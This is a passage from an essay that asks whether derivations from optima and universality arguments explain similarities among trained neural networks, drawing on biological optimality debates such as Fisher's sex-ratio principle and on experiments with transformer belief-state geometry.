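*C*w and *C*b depend on how widely the initial weights and biases vary. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's total. *g*(*K*) is the average squared output of the activation when its input has variance *K*. So the variance flows, each layer is one step, and a fixed point is a variance that a layer leaves unchanged.

ReLU sets the negative half of the bell curve to zero, so *g*(*K*) = *K*/2. If *C*w is 2 and *C*b is zero, the variance stays the same at every layer, whatever it was at the start. If *C*w is 2.2, the variance grows by 10 percent per layer, or 117-fold over 50 layers. *C*w is a relevant parameter, like the temperature of a magnet, and someone has to set it to the critical value.

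Other activations behave differently even at the critical value. For tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 and −1, each layer changes a small variance *K* to about

*K* − 2*K*²,

and for the sine function to about

*K* − *K*².

Both variances approach a fixed point at zero in proportion to 1/*l*, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves them. After 50 layers the variance is about 0.01 for tanh and 0.02 for sine, whether it started at 0.5 or at 1. The two functions belong to one class because they share this rate of decay, even though their values differ, just as critical temperatures differ among fluids. The finer details of each curve contribute only higher powers of *K*, which become negligible as *K* shrinks.

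Swish and GELU, smooth relatives of ReLU, form a third class, in which a small variance grows until it reaches a fixed point above zero. Lesser and Chowdhury mixed two classes by giving each neuron either tanh or Swish at random. At a certain proportion, the shrinking from tanh and the growth from Swish cancel, and the variance stays the same from layer to layer. When they trained such networks on pictures of digits and clothing, performance was best near that proportion. Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, derives different classes for bursts of activity in random networks, where the activation function also determines the class.

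This theory meets Batterman's standard because it shows why the distribution of the weights and the finer shape of the activation don't matter. But it explains only how strongly signals pass through a network before training. We can't predict from a signal's variance whether a neuron will learn to detect edges or cats, and the flow describes changes from layer to layer, not during training. Networks in the same class could therefore learn different circuits, and networks in different classes could learn similar features. Convolutional vision networks typically use ReLU, while vision transformers typically use GELU. Yet Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found no significant difference between these designs in how often their features recurred in other models.

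### Why the differences might not matter

Huh and colleagues come closest to giving an explanation of Batterman's kind for learned representations. They suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and that training favors simple solutions. These are reasons to expect less variety. Their mathematical argument, unlike these three reasons, identifies which differences between networks stop mattering.

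It concerns *contrastive* learning, in which a network learns to tell observations that occurred close together in time from observations paired at random. For the networks they consider, the best representation makes the similarity of *a* and *b* equal to

log(P(*a* given *b*)/P(*a*)) + a constant.

Suppose snow appears in 2 percent of all scenes but in 20 percent of those close to a scene with skis. The ratio is 10, so the similarity between snow and skis is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, plus the constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the descriptions of snow and skis occur together as often as the pictures do, so the best vision model and the best language model assign the same similarity.

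Like Fisher's argument about the sex ratio, this argument shows without renormalization that a difference is irrelevant. But it assumes that training reaches the optimum and that pictures and descriptions correspond one to one. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that longer captions improved alignment, as one would expect if missing information were the obstacle. Koepke and colleagues found the same, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all distances, agreement between vision and language models was still only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two vision models. Either long captions still omit something important, or the two kinds of model organize the same information differently.

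A theorem by Shi and colleagues comes closer to what the measurements show. In a simplified contrastive model, two learners with different objectives end up with the same order of distances but different distances, because each objective transforms the same underlying relation in its own way. If one learner's distances are 1, 2 and 3 and the other's are 1, 4 and 9, every input has the same nearest neighbor in both. In the physicist's terms, the choice between these objectives is relevant to the distances but irrelevant to their order. This would explain why different models' neighbors match more closely than their distances do. However, when Shi and colleagues tested trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, the results contradicted several of their predictions.

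There are derivations for idealized learners and similarities among real networks, but nobody has shown that the derivations explain the similarities. Until someone does, calling the real networks a universality class labels their resemblance without explaining it.

Some philosophers object to the "Platonic" part of the hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but points out that the reality in Huh and colleagues' account is a probability distribution over events, which isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) questions the step from convergence to a single underlying reality. Both objections seem fair, but an explanation of Batterman's kind doesn't need that step. It only has to show that certain statistics of the data determine the representation and that the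 other differences don't affect it.

### A shared world or shared sources

Models might also resemble one another because their makers do similar things. Huh and colleagues mention this possibility themselves, noting that researchers often want models that perform like people and build them for the same hardware. The training data overlap too. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama and PaLM all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

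A shared architecture isn't enough to make networks similar. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports almost no similarity between networks with random weights, even when they have the same architecture. But separating the effects of shared training data from those of the world's shared structure is an open problem, according to the same paper.

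Li and colleagues varied the overlap in data and in task separately. In one set of experiments, two networks learned the same task from datasets that shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. In another, the networks saw the same pictures of colored shapes and digits, but the overlap in the labels they learned varied. At the lowest overlap, one network named the shape and the other the digit, and at the highest, both named the shape, digit and color. The networks' similarity generally rose with either kind of overlap.

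They also measured how much information the overlap gives about the similarity, and got 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both varied together. These figures don't show that task matters more than data, because they measure how closely similarity follows overlap, not how much similarity overlap adds, and they come from different networks and datasets. The networks were small, and each pair had the same architecture. Even the datasets with no examples in common were parts of one collection, so the networks still learned from pictures of the same world, chosen by whoever assembled the collection.

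Mahner and colleagues compared a wider range of networks. They used 50 dimensions per model to describe how each of 162 vision models grouped 22,248 pictures, then scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. The highest score was 0.54, whereas repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave 0.84. The dimensions that recurred most often tended to represent categories such as animals or food. Neither architecture nor dataset size had a significant effect, and seven models trained on different web collections had unusually similar scores.

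This is evidence that models can be alike without training on the same files. It is weaker evidence that they can be alike without any shared source, because all those web collections consist of pictures that people chose to take and post. The subject matter of the pictures does seem to matter. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

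Models whose dimensions recurred more often also better predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques, with a correlation of 0.74. Since monkeys don't learn from web pages, this favors the explanation that models are alike because they learn about the same world, not because their training data comes from the same human source. But the test pictures came from a collection organized by human categories, and further training to match human judgments of similarity made eight of nine models more like the rest, so a common human source can also make models alike.

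An experiment to separate the two explanations would need worlds that the researchers control. Imagine two simulated worlds with the same objects. In one, cups appear with saucers and dogs with balls, and in the other, cups appear with balls and dogs with saucers. The researchers give each object an arbitrary appearance, so that looks don't reveal which objects belong together. They collect data from each world in several independent ways, with different cameras and different rules for choosing scenes, and train networks of several designs. Then they compare all the networks on the same pictures of single objects. The explanations predict opposite results:

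| Networks compared | If the shared world matters | If shared sources and design matter |
|---|---|---|
| Same world, separate data, different designs | Similar neighbors | Different neighbors |
| Different worlds, same collection method and design | Different neighbors | Similar neighbors |

Both causes may contribute, so researchers should measure how much similarity each adds. They would need calibrated scores for both small and large neighborhoods, and they would need to compare networks that differ only in their random seeds to see how much agreement is possible. They should also vary the networks' size, because the Platonic hypothesis predicts that the effect of a shared world grows with capability.

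If networks trained in the same world turned out alike despite their separate data and designs, this would show that those differences hadn't mattered, but not why. To test one explanation, the researchers could calculate from the co-occurrences which objects should be neighbors before they train any networks, then switch between two contrastive objectives. If the theorem applies to these networks, the switch should change the distances between objects but not their order.

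## Can a derivation from an optimum be tested, or will it fit any outcome?

Anyone who already knows an outcome can look for a quantity that it maximizes. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused biologists of doing this routinely. Their paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, is named after the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect made them for the mosaics, but any dome on round arches has such spaces. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one adaptive story about a trait failed, biologists replaced it with another and never considered that the trait might not be an adaptation.

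### Choosing the constraint to fit the answer

A model of viruses shows how easy this would be. Potochnik, in *Explanatory Independence and Epistemic Interdependence*, discusses bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Many of them build new particles inside a bacterium and then burst it. A phage that bursts its host early starts the next generation sooner, and one that waits releases more particles. Let *A* be the time from the first finished particle to the burst, *p*(*A*) the number of particles released, and *L* the average length of the rest of the life cycle. The best *A* maximizes

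ln *p*(*A*)/(*L* + *A*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a phage makes 10 particles a minute, so *p*(*A*) = 10*A*. The best *A* then satisfies

*L* = *A*(ln(10*A*) − 1).

The phage should wait 10 minutes if *L* is 36 minutes, 20 if *L* is 86, and 30 if *L* is 141. A biologist who saw phages burst their hosts after 20 minutes, and was free to choose *L*, could pick 86 and report a perfect fit. Changing the currency gives the biologist even more freedom. If phages maximized the number of particles per host instead of their rate of growth, they should wait for as long as the host can keep producing.

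This freedom disappears when someone measures *L* separately. Parker, for example, measured the dung flies' search time, so he couldn't adjust it to make his prediction of 41 minutes match the observed 36.

Measuring the quantities in a model doesn't test its other assumptions. The phage model assumes that bursting the host is the only way to reproduce, although some phages leak out of a living host instead. It also assumes that the timing of the burst can evolve without changing other traits. Potochnik describes how, in 2004, the biologist J. J. Bull and others used genetics to check both assumptions. They found that the genes for bursting and for leaking differ so much that a few mutations couldn't turn one system into the other, and that the genes that control timing have few other effects.

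Potochnik concludes that the optimality model explains the timing on its own, because phages with large and small genomes control it through different genes but show the same pattern. She adds that biologists still need the genetics to find out whether the model is right. Genetic models in turn need ecological work, because they include numbers for the strength of selection that only such work can confirm. She quotes a 2007 paper on egg-laying in weevils that calls its genetic models speculative until someone measures those numbers.

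This seems to be the right answer to part of Gould and Lewontin's charge, since a biologist can leave the genes out of an explanation and still have to study them. Without that study, a model can miss a constraint, as in Potochnik's example of *Cerion*, a West Indian land snail. In a shell of a given size, larger whorls mean fewer whorls, so an optimality model that let the two vary independently would fail however well its author chose the currency. No complete list of such constraints exists, so nobody can check them all, but each check Bull and his coauthors made could have counted against the model.

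### Fit for individuals as well as averages

Even when every quantity has been measured, someone has to decide how closely a prediction must match the data. If nobody decides this in advance, people can judge the same results differently. Orzack and Sober (1994) give an example in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*. After John Werren published data on the sex ratios of a parasitic wasp in 1980, one pair of authors wrote that the data met the predictions "with incredible precision", while another author saw "a great deal of scatter".

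Orzack and Sober distinguish three claims about a trait:

- Natural selection played some role in its evolution.
- Natural selection was an important cause.
- Natural selection is a sufficient explanation, and the trait is the best of the locally available options.

If a model predicts more daughters than sons and a population produces more daughters, this supports the claim that selection was important, but it doesn't show that the trait is optimal. Before concluding that it is, Orzack and Sober require the predicted and observed numbers to agree within sampling error and individuals to fit the prediction equally well.

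Orzack and Sober also require individuals to match the prediction, because a population's average can match it when no individual does. Hamilton's fungus gnats, for example, have an even sex ratio overall but single-sex broods. Orzack and Sober expect selection to slightly favor mothers who each produce the equilibrium mix of sons and daughters, because chance keeps a finite population from staying exactly at its equilibrium.

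Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets that met both requirements. One concerned the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*, whose females either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. In New Hampshire, the observed mix of digging and entering was close to the prediction; chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least as large about 44 percent of the time. The females also didn't differ significantly from one another. In Michigan, the same model failed. The other set concerned 12 strains of the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but the ratios didn't match the predicted values and the strains differed, so they concluded that selection was important but the behavior was not optimal.

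The failures in Michigan and in *Nasonia* show that these models don't fit every outcome. The success in New Hampshire is less secure because a digger wasp makes only about 12 of these decisions in her life. If her probability of digging is 60 percent each time, her observed share will typically be off by 14 percentage points by chance, so moderate differences between wasps would be hard to detect. Orzack and Sober acknowledge that small samples make individuals look alike and so favor optimality.

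They also allow a biologist to revise a failed model by adding a constraint, provided that independent evidence supports the constraint and that individuals fit the revised model equally well. This is a good rule because it permits ordinary correction of mistakes but still excludes choosing *L* after seeing the outcome.

Their larger proposal was to run 40 or 50 such tests. If 45 of 50 traits turned out to be optimal, they would conclude that most traits above the molecular level are optimal. A fair sample of 50 traits would be hard to choose, since nobody has a list of all traits, and biologists tend to build optimality models for traits that look well designed. Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, call both the hypothesis and the test "seriously flawed". Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, objects that biologists who use an optimality model seldom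 mean that selection is the only important influence. On her account, a model can represent the role of selection accurately even if the trait isn't optimal. The *Nasonia* models may be examples of this.

### What an equilibrium erases

A ball at the bottom of a bowl may have rolled there, or someone may have placed it there. Even a perfect fit to an equilibrium doesn't show that the process in the model produced the outcome, and the closer the system gets to equilibrium, the less evidence of that process remains.

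In 2020 Brendan Zietsch and others used Swedish population records to test Fisher's account of the human sex ratio. If a tendency to have sons is inherited, siblings should often share it, and cousins should be the same sex slightly more often than chance predicts. The study found no such pattern among 14 million pairs of cousins. The estimated heritability, the share of the variation due to genetic differences, was 0.00058 (95 percent confidence interval −0.00076 to 0.00196). Zietsch and his coauthors concluded that Fisher's principle can't explain the human ratio, since selection needs heritable differences to act on. They proposed instead that about half of all sperm carry a Y chromosome because of how cells divide.

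Orzack and Hardy (2021), in *Does the lack of heritability of human sex ratios require a rethink*, reply that Fisher's account requires heritable differences while the population is approaching the equilibrium, but not after it gets there. An even ratio is compatible with zero heritability, if everyone has the same genes for it, and with the highest possible heritability, if half the population has genes for sons and half for daughters. They write that reaching the equilibrium "erases the evidence of the causal process". The selection may have happened when apes, primates or even the first mammals evolved, and the X and Y chromosomes may be a result of it. Lehtonen also defends Fisher against the Swedish result in *Fisher's principle remains a plausible explanation for human sex ratio evolution*.

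A trait must be heritable while it evolves, but it needn't stay heritable. Sober's example in *Philosophy of Biology* is the opposable thumb. Some of our ancestors had one and others didn't, and the difference was genetic. Once everyone had the genes, the remaining differences in who had thumbs were mostly due to things like industrial accidents.

Selection still removes mutations that damage the thumb, but it does little to remove a new mutation for having more sons when the sex ratio is even. Extra sons are then neither an advantage nor a disadvantage, so such mutations should accumulate. *In search of the genetic variants of human sex ratio at birth* (Song and Zhang, 2024) reports that Zietsch and his coauthors answered their critics with simulations in which heritable variation, once present, persisted. This is a strong reply unless mutations that affect the human sex ratio are very rare,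 as they might be if sperm production is hard to bias.

Song and Zhang question the Swedish result itself, because a person's tendency to have sons is very hard to measure from two or three children. If the tendency has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, its variance is 0.000625, and the variance in the sex of a single child is 0.25, or 400 times larger. They simulated half a million people whose tendency was as heritable as height (0.43), then generated their children at random. They could recover a heritability of only about 0.0007, which lies inside the Swedish confidence interval. They also searched the DNA of 431,735 British people and found one rare variant whose carriers had fewer brothers (47 percent of their siblings, against 52 percent for everyone else), though they warn that the finding may be spurious.

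*No Evidence of Genetic Basis to Variation in Human Offspring Sex Ratio* (Harper, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Zietsch, identifies a mistake in this argument. Song and Zhang had calculated that the Swedish study had less than a 0.1 percent chance of detecting a fairly common variant that shifts the chance of a son by 10 percentage points, but they had used a significance threshold meant for millions of simultaneous tests. With the right threshold, the chance is 90 percent. Harper and colleagues also applied a stricter filter to the results of the evolutionary simulations. Of 40 combinations of mutation rate and mutation size, only three let the sex ratio evolve at least halfway to a new optimum while keeping heritability low enough to fit the data.

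Three combinations out of 40 don't amount to a 7.5 percent probability, because the researchers chose which combinations to try and nobody knows the true rates. Harper and colleagues give reasons to think the three are unrealistic, such as the very large number of genes that influence most complex traits. But their calculations also show that the Swedish data, while evidence against large inherited differences, are only weak evidence about small ones. If the tendency varied as much as Song and Zhang assumed and had a heritability of 40 percent, the study would have detected the inherited differences only 13 percent of the time. If it varied twice as much, the figure would be 92 percent.

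The history of this evidence illustrates Gould and Lewontin's worry better than any of the models. In 1994 Orzack and Sober cited the apparent lack of genetic variation in the human sex ratio as support for the claim that the ratio is optimal, because it meant individuals were alike. In 2020 Zietsch and his coauthors cited the same lack as evidence against Fisher. Fisher's model alone allows either little or much variation at equilibrium. It predicts one or the other only when combined with an assumption about how often mutations arise, and the two sides now disagree about that assumption. By 2021 Orzack had become more cautious, writing with Hardy that it remains unresolved whether and when Fisher's process influenced the human ratio.

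The direct way to test an equilibrium is to push the system away from it and see whether it returns. Orzack and Hardy cite a 1990 experiment by David Conover and David Van Voorhees in which a balanced sex ratio evolved in a fish, the Atlantic silverside. Temperature influences the sex of these fish, so their sex ratio is easier to shift than that of mammals. The experiment shows that Fisher's process can produce a balanced sex ratio, but not that it did so in our ancestors.

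### Networks can be trained again

Researchers can retrain a network from any weights they like, whereas they can't rerun the evolution of mammals with twice as many females. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that observations of a network are exact, experiments on it are perfectly repeatable, and researchers can change any part of it at any moment. They also require the intermediate steps in an explanation to match the network's own intermediate values, in addition to getting the outputs right, much as Orzack and Sober require individuals to match as well as averages. Morwani and colleagues' theorem about modular addition met a similar standard, since it described every neuron.

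But good access doesn't prevent explanations after the fact. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, invented a deliberately absurd one. They counted how many of a network's weights were prime numbers after rounding and showed that the count tracked its performance on new data, both during grokking and in *double descent*, where error on new data falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. They conclude that a theory needs to predict something beyond the results that suggested it, and recommend that researchers register predictions in advance.

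They mostly judge theories by practical usefulness, but an explanation of a tiny network could be correct and of no use to anyone. An experiment could more easily show the problem with counting how many weights round to a prime number. Very small changes to many weights would alter the count and leave the network's performance almost the same.

### A shape predicted from the training data

Adam Shai and colleagues gave a much better example in 2024, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They worked out what a network would have to track to predict a sequence as well as possible, then looked for it inside trained transformers.

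One of their sequences comes from a process with three hidden states, A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state 90 percent of the time at each step and moves to each of the others 5 percent of the time. It then produces the letter of its new state with probability 85 percent, and each other letter with probability 7.5 percent. An observer sees only the letters. The best the observer can do is to maintain a probability for each state and update it by Bayes' rule:

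| Letters seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, then A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, then B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |
| B, then A | 59.3% | 35.5% | 5.2% |

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each row is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, which anyone can calculate before training a network. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next letter. They then looked for a linear map from the 64 numbers in its last layer to the triangle, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal.

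The linear map allowed some freedom in fitting, but not much. There are 59,049 sequences of ten letters, and the map has only 65 adjustable numbers for each coordinate, so it couldn't have turned an arbitrary arrangement of points into the predicted one.

A more serious doubt is whether the result shows anything beyond accurate prediction. In this process, the chance that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the current probability of state A. The correct predictions therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal. Any network that predicts the letters well must contain this information, although it needn't store it in a form that a linear map can read.

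Another of their processes distinguishes between the two possibilities. It produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and then starts again. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start, after a first bit of 0, and after a first bit of 1, but these three situations give different predictions for the next two bits. From the start, any pair can follow. After a 0, the next two bits must be 00 or 11, and after a 1, they must be 01 or 10. A network that represented only its next prediction would treat the three situations alike. Shai and colleagues found that their transformer represented such situations differently, though the full pattern appeared only when they combined the activity of several layers.

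This is good evidence that training to predict the next item can produce a representation of more than the next item. The optimum doesn't strictly require this representation at that point in the sequence, because a transformer can attend to the earlier bits when they become relevant.

A transformer's attention also combines earlier letters in parallel, while Bayes' rule in the form above takes them one at a time. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Mateusz Piotrowski and others, 2025) added this constraint to the theory. The revised theory predicted a different pattern in the middle of a one-layer network, along with details of the attention weights, and the trained networks matched both. Gould and Lewontin warned about adding constraints, but this one came from the network's known design and led to further predictions that could have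 been wrong.

In the same year, Paul Riechers and others went further in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They used sequences that can't be predicted perfectly with any finite set of ordinary hidden states, but can be with a compact description borrowed from quantum theory. The networks' activity had the geometry of this compact description and was largely the same across network designs.

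### Errors predicted from next-word training

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues used the same objective to predict mistakes. They reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better when the task, the input or the correct answer is common in such text, even on tasks where frequency shouldn't matter. They tested this on eleven tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time.

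One task was to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The rule is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one.

The optimum alone doesn't imply that a model will decode less accurately when the correct sentence is an unlikely one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer is proportional to how likely the sentence is in general, multiplied by how likely the coded message is if that sentence is the answer. For a perfect decoder, the second factor is zero for every wrong sentence, so the correct one has the highest probability however unlikely it is in general. The prediction also assumes that the model decodes imperfectly. Suppose the decoding evidence supports the correct sentence over a wrong one by 4 to 1. If the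 correct sentence is ten times as likely in general, the odds become 40 to 1. If it is a tenth as likely, they become 4 to 10, and the wrong answer is more probable.

This is a qualitative success by Orzack and Sober's standard, because McCoy and colleagues predicted which messages would be harder but not the figures of 51 and 13 percent. The result shows that the objective matters, but not that the model is close to the optimum. The pattern also isn't unique to next-word training, since a person reading a smudged letter would guess likely words too.

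In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, which had been further trained to reason through problems before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. The new objective greatly improved the results but didn't remove the gap between likely and unlikely answers. This fits their account, but o1 had gone through next-word training first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either objective. A cleaner experiment would train small models from scratch on texts that differ only in which sentences are common, and check whether the errors shift to whichever sentences are rare.

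### Changing the objective and the seed

That experiment is one of three tests that can distinguish an explanation from a fit. The simplest is to write down the prediction before looking at the result, including the currency, the constraints and how close a match has to be. Suppose a researcher tries 20 currencies unrelated to the circuit, and each has a 5 percent chance of matching it by luck. The chance that at least one will match is 64 percent. A reader who sees only the successful one can't tell that the researcher tried others.

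A prediction made in advance can still succeed for the wrong reason, so researchers should also change the objective and predict how the circuit will change. In Shai and colleagues' three-letter process, for example, they could make each hidden state produce its own letter 60 percent of the time instead of 85. After two As, the best estimate for state A would then fall from 97.5 percent to 79, and the whole pattern would shrink away from the corners of the triangle. A network trained on the new sequences should match the new pattern better than the old one. If it matched both equally well, too much of the match would be coming from the linear map rather than the network.

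The remaining test is to keep the objective and change the random seed. The parts of the circuit that the derivation describes should stay the same, though the rest may vary. This test is needed because in Schaeffer and colleagues' path-tracking networks, some runs developed grid cells while others that differed only in their seed did not. But stability across seeds isn't enough, because if the same circuit appears with every seed and also with objectives for which the theory predicts a different one, something else the networks share, such as their architecture, probably explains it.
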